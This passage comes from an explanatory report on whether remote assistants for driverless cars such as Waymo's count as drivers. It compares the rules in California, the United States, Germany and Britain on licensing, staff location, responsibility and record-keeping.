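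Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds when it asks for help, then return to Level 4. J3016 allows such changes during a trip, but Level 2 fits this case badly because a Level 2 driver watches the road throughout and can brake at once. An assistant who answers one question and moves on to another car neither watches throughout nor can brake, so treating her as a Level 2 driver would give her duties she cannot carry out.

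Koopman cares less about the label than about whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe. Waymo could agree and still deny that its assistants drive. Koopman had also challenged the company to say in writing that its assistants are not drivers, and later that month Waymo wrote that its service "does not rely on remote drivers".

### Three cases

Who is responsible depends on who had the information, who could have prevented the harm and who had the last word.

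| Case | Who had the information | Who could prevent the harm | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes/no answer releases a stopped car | The car had sensor data but was unsure; the assistant interpreted what it sent | The assistant, by answering correctly or admitting doubt; the car, by waiting | The ADS formally, but in effect the assistant if the software trusts one answer |
| An assistant draws a path around an obstacle | The car had the distances and movements; the assistant understood why the lane was blocked | Mostly the car, by braking or declining the path | The ADS |
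| A passenger tells the car to overtake | The car, which can measure the gap and the oncoming traffic | The car | The ADS |

Koopman's argument is strongest when the agent gives a yes/no answer. In Austin, the car lacked one fact, and the agent's answer decided whether the car went. The agent did the recognising a human driver would have done. But the company had decided what the agent would see, how the question was worded and how much weight the software gave to a single reply. An agent shown a blurred image and offered only "yes" and "no" would have had little chance of preventing the error.

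Suggesting a path looks more like driving, because planning manoeuvres is also on the list of driving tasks. Yet the car can check a path better than it can check a fact about a signal. The list is therefore a poor guide to responsibility, since it covers both kinds of help but doesn't show which mistakes the car can catch. If the assistant marks a detected object as harmless and the car stops avoiding it, however, she takes on much of a driver's responsibility for that stretch of road.

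If Koopman's principle means that anyone whose words can determine a dangerous manoeuvre shares the driver's role, a passenger who says "overtake now" would become a driver whenever the car did so. That is hard to accept for someone in the back seat who has no training and no duty to watch the road. The principle works better if it covers only people the car relies on, because it asked them a question and acts on the reply. If a car overtakes into oncoming traffic because a passenger told it to, the company has designed it to rely on the wrong person. A passenger who lies about an officer's signal might deserve some blame, but she still would not be driving.

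In a Level 2 car, by contrast, a person in the driver's seat who tells the system to change lanes is still the driver. She has to check the gap herself and can cancel the manoeuvre. A person's responsibility when giving the same instruction therefore depends on where she sits and which system the car uses.

### Overseas staff and driving licences

A March 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that Waymo was the only one of seven companies with remote assistants overseas and the only one where a substantial share of them had no US driving licence. Its staff in the Philippines hold local licences instead. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that the US half of Waymo's remote assistance workforce is based in Arizona and Michigan. The senator's staff, not a Senate committee, wrote the Markey report, and they relied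 on what the companies told him.

In a letter to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) warned that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. The office later argued that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one, because the rules of the road differ, and that a centre abroad may be subject to foreign data-protection and cybersecurity law.

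Waymo replies that all its agents must have and keep a driving licence. It checks their driving history and criminal record, tests them for drugs, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition.

These checks are relevant to the work but don't address the objection about road rules. A test on the rules of each city an agent serves would address it better than either kind of licence. An American licence doesn't prove that its holder knows every state's rules, and the agent who made the mistake in Austin was working in Michigan. Getting a licence can also require physical abilities that the job doesn't. Motional told Markey's staff that it makes an exception for a few assistants who can't get a licence because of a physical disability, though they may still be very good at tasks such as recognising a school bus's stop arm.

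Whether or not the law counts advice as driving, location matters because American officials can inspect a centre in Michigan and question its staff more easily than they can abroad. The danger if someone seizes a centre depends on which instructions the car can reject. An intruder who can only send advice could not steer a car into a wall it has detected, but could send false answers about signals to many cars at once.

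### California's rules

California regulates remote drivers much more strictly than assistants. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the state had adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had first proposed individual permits for both groups. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department dropped the permit for assistants after comments that they do not perform the driving task. It also thought permits would be a burden in a job with high turnover. Companies must still keep records of assistants' driving licences.

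The January 2026 draft, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), closely follows J3016 in its definitions of both jobs. It lists recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, which gives Koopman's argument some support. But it describes advice as a separate activity that "does not include remote driving", so an ordinary answer to a question almost certainly counts as assistance.

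Under the draft's testing rules, a remote driver needs a permit and must have held a valid licence for the previous three years. During that time, she must not have had more than one violation point or caused a crash that injured or killed someone. She also must not have been convicted of driving under the influence in the last ten years. The company must train and certify her for each type of remote driving task, keep a list of who is certified for what, and describe how it will prevent errors caused by fatigue.

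Senate Bill 1246 became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028 (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). The final text requires a remote driver to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California (GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026). This requirement does not mention assistants, so Waymo can keep its Philippine staff as long as they only assist.

Earlier versions of the bill went further, and the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) analysis of the May version still listed new requirements for both assistants and drivers. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill treated the two jobs alike, requiring a California licence for both, despite "vast differences" between them. By the time the bill reached the governor, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor,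 Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, mentioned location and licence rules only for remote drivers.

The change left an inconsistency in the statute. Its opening findings still state that people "providing remote input" to a moving car must be in the United States, because of the delay. An assistant's answer is clearly remote input, but the binding section covers only remote drivers. The statute defines a remote driver as someone who performs the driving task's "fallback", without mentioning the task itself. That definition applies to a different chapter from the location rule, and the location rule has no definition of its own. A court may therefore have to decide who counts as a remote driver, particularly in borderline cases, such as when a Waymo employee uses a tool to prompt a car to creep out of a traffic lane.

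Some duties apply whether remote staff are advising or driving. From July 2028, a company must have enough assistants or remote drivers to respond immediately to every request, unless a wider network failure cuts off the car. It must also have enough network capacity for the most simultaneous sessions it has planned for. The person who answers the emergency line must already be able to immobilise a car or make it move as an official directs. Lawmakers were evidently willing to give remote staff considerable power over a car without deciding that they drive it.

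### Federal proposals, Germany and Britain

US federal law has no standard for remote assistance. On the day of the report, Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill to regulate where assistants work, their qualifications, connection delays and what companies must report. He also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. The bill would regulate assistance itself, so applying it would not require proof that an assistant drives.

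A separate bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, takes the same approach for driverless trucks. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reported in May that the bill would require assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers to be in the United States or its territories. The bill treats these as separate jobs but applies the same location rule to all three, whereas California's new statute restricts only remote drivers.

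Germany has separate rules for the two activities. A Level 4 car must check any manoeuvre that its remote "technical supervisor" suggests. As Shi and colleagues explain, it must also enter a minimal risk condition if continuing would break a traffic rule. It would therefore stop behind the double-parked van and report to the supervisor before anyone considered crossing the line. The supervisor need not watch continuously, but after such a stop she must investigate its cause and whether it was necessary, and document the result before the car leaves the minimal risk condition.

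Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, under an ordinance that expires after five years. Shi and colleagues classify a person's role by where their input enters the software. By that test, Germany's technical supervisor is an assistant, because the car must still be able to evaluate the supervisor's proposals. Germany nevertheless requires engineering qualifications for the role, so a country can set a high standard for advisers without calling them drivers.

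Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Under this test, a car remains autonomous when an assistant answers a question about a school bus, but not when a remote supervisor watches the video ready to brake, even if she never acts. The Act also provides for licensed operators to oversee journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

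| Place | Status in late 2026 | What counts as advice | What counts as driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | DMV rules adopted in April; statute in effect from July 2028 | Information, advice or revised goals for the ADS | Real-time performance of part or all of the driving task |
| United States | Proposals | Covered by the proposed rules | Treated like advice in the truck bill's location rule |
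| Germany | In force; remote driving allowed for five years | A manoeuvre that the car must check and may refuse | Controlling the car from a distance |
| Britain | Act passed in 2024, not yet fully in effect | Help without control of the car or readiness to intervene at once | Controlling the car's motion; watching in order to intervene also ends autonomous travel |

### Blame and records

Koopman quotes Waymo's help pages, which describe the car as "responsible for its own driving at all times". He objects that a car is not a legal person and cannot be responsible for anything. California holds the company responsible. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that, under the state's new rules, police can cite the company for a moving violation when no human driver is in the car.

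Calling the assistant a driver could weaken that arrangement. In the DMV's draft, an officer's notice to the company covers a violation in autonomous mode, which means while the ADS is performing the driving task. If an assistant's answer counted as driving, a company might argue that the car had left autonomous mode and that the assistant was at fault. Koopman wants more accountability from the companies, but the label could shift blame to an employee who had a poor picture and a few seconds to answer. After a crash, the injured person would probably sue the company either way, since employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work.

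To divide responsibility fairly, an investigator needs the question the assistant was asked, the images she saw, her answer, the times, and what the software did with the answer. The cause may be her training if the images were clear, but it is the design if one doubtful "No" was enough to release the car. SB 1246 requires quarterly records on immobilised cars, crashes, obstructions and requests from emergency officials, but not on wrong answers from assistants. The DMV must publish summaries for each company.

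The statute's fines also concern obstruction more than advice. A court may impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official has asked for a technician. A car that passed a school bus on an assistant's advice and drove on would not incur that fine, although police could still cite the company for the violation.
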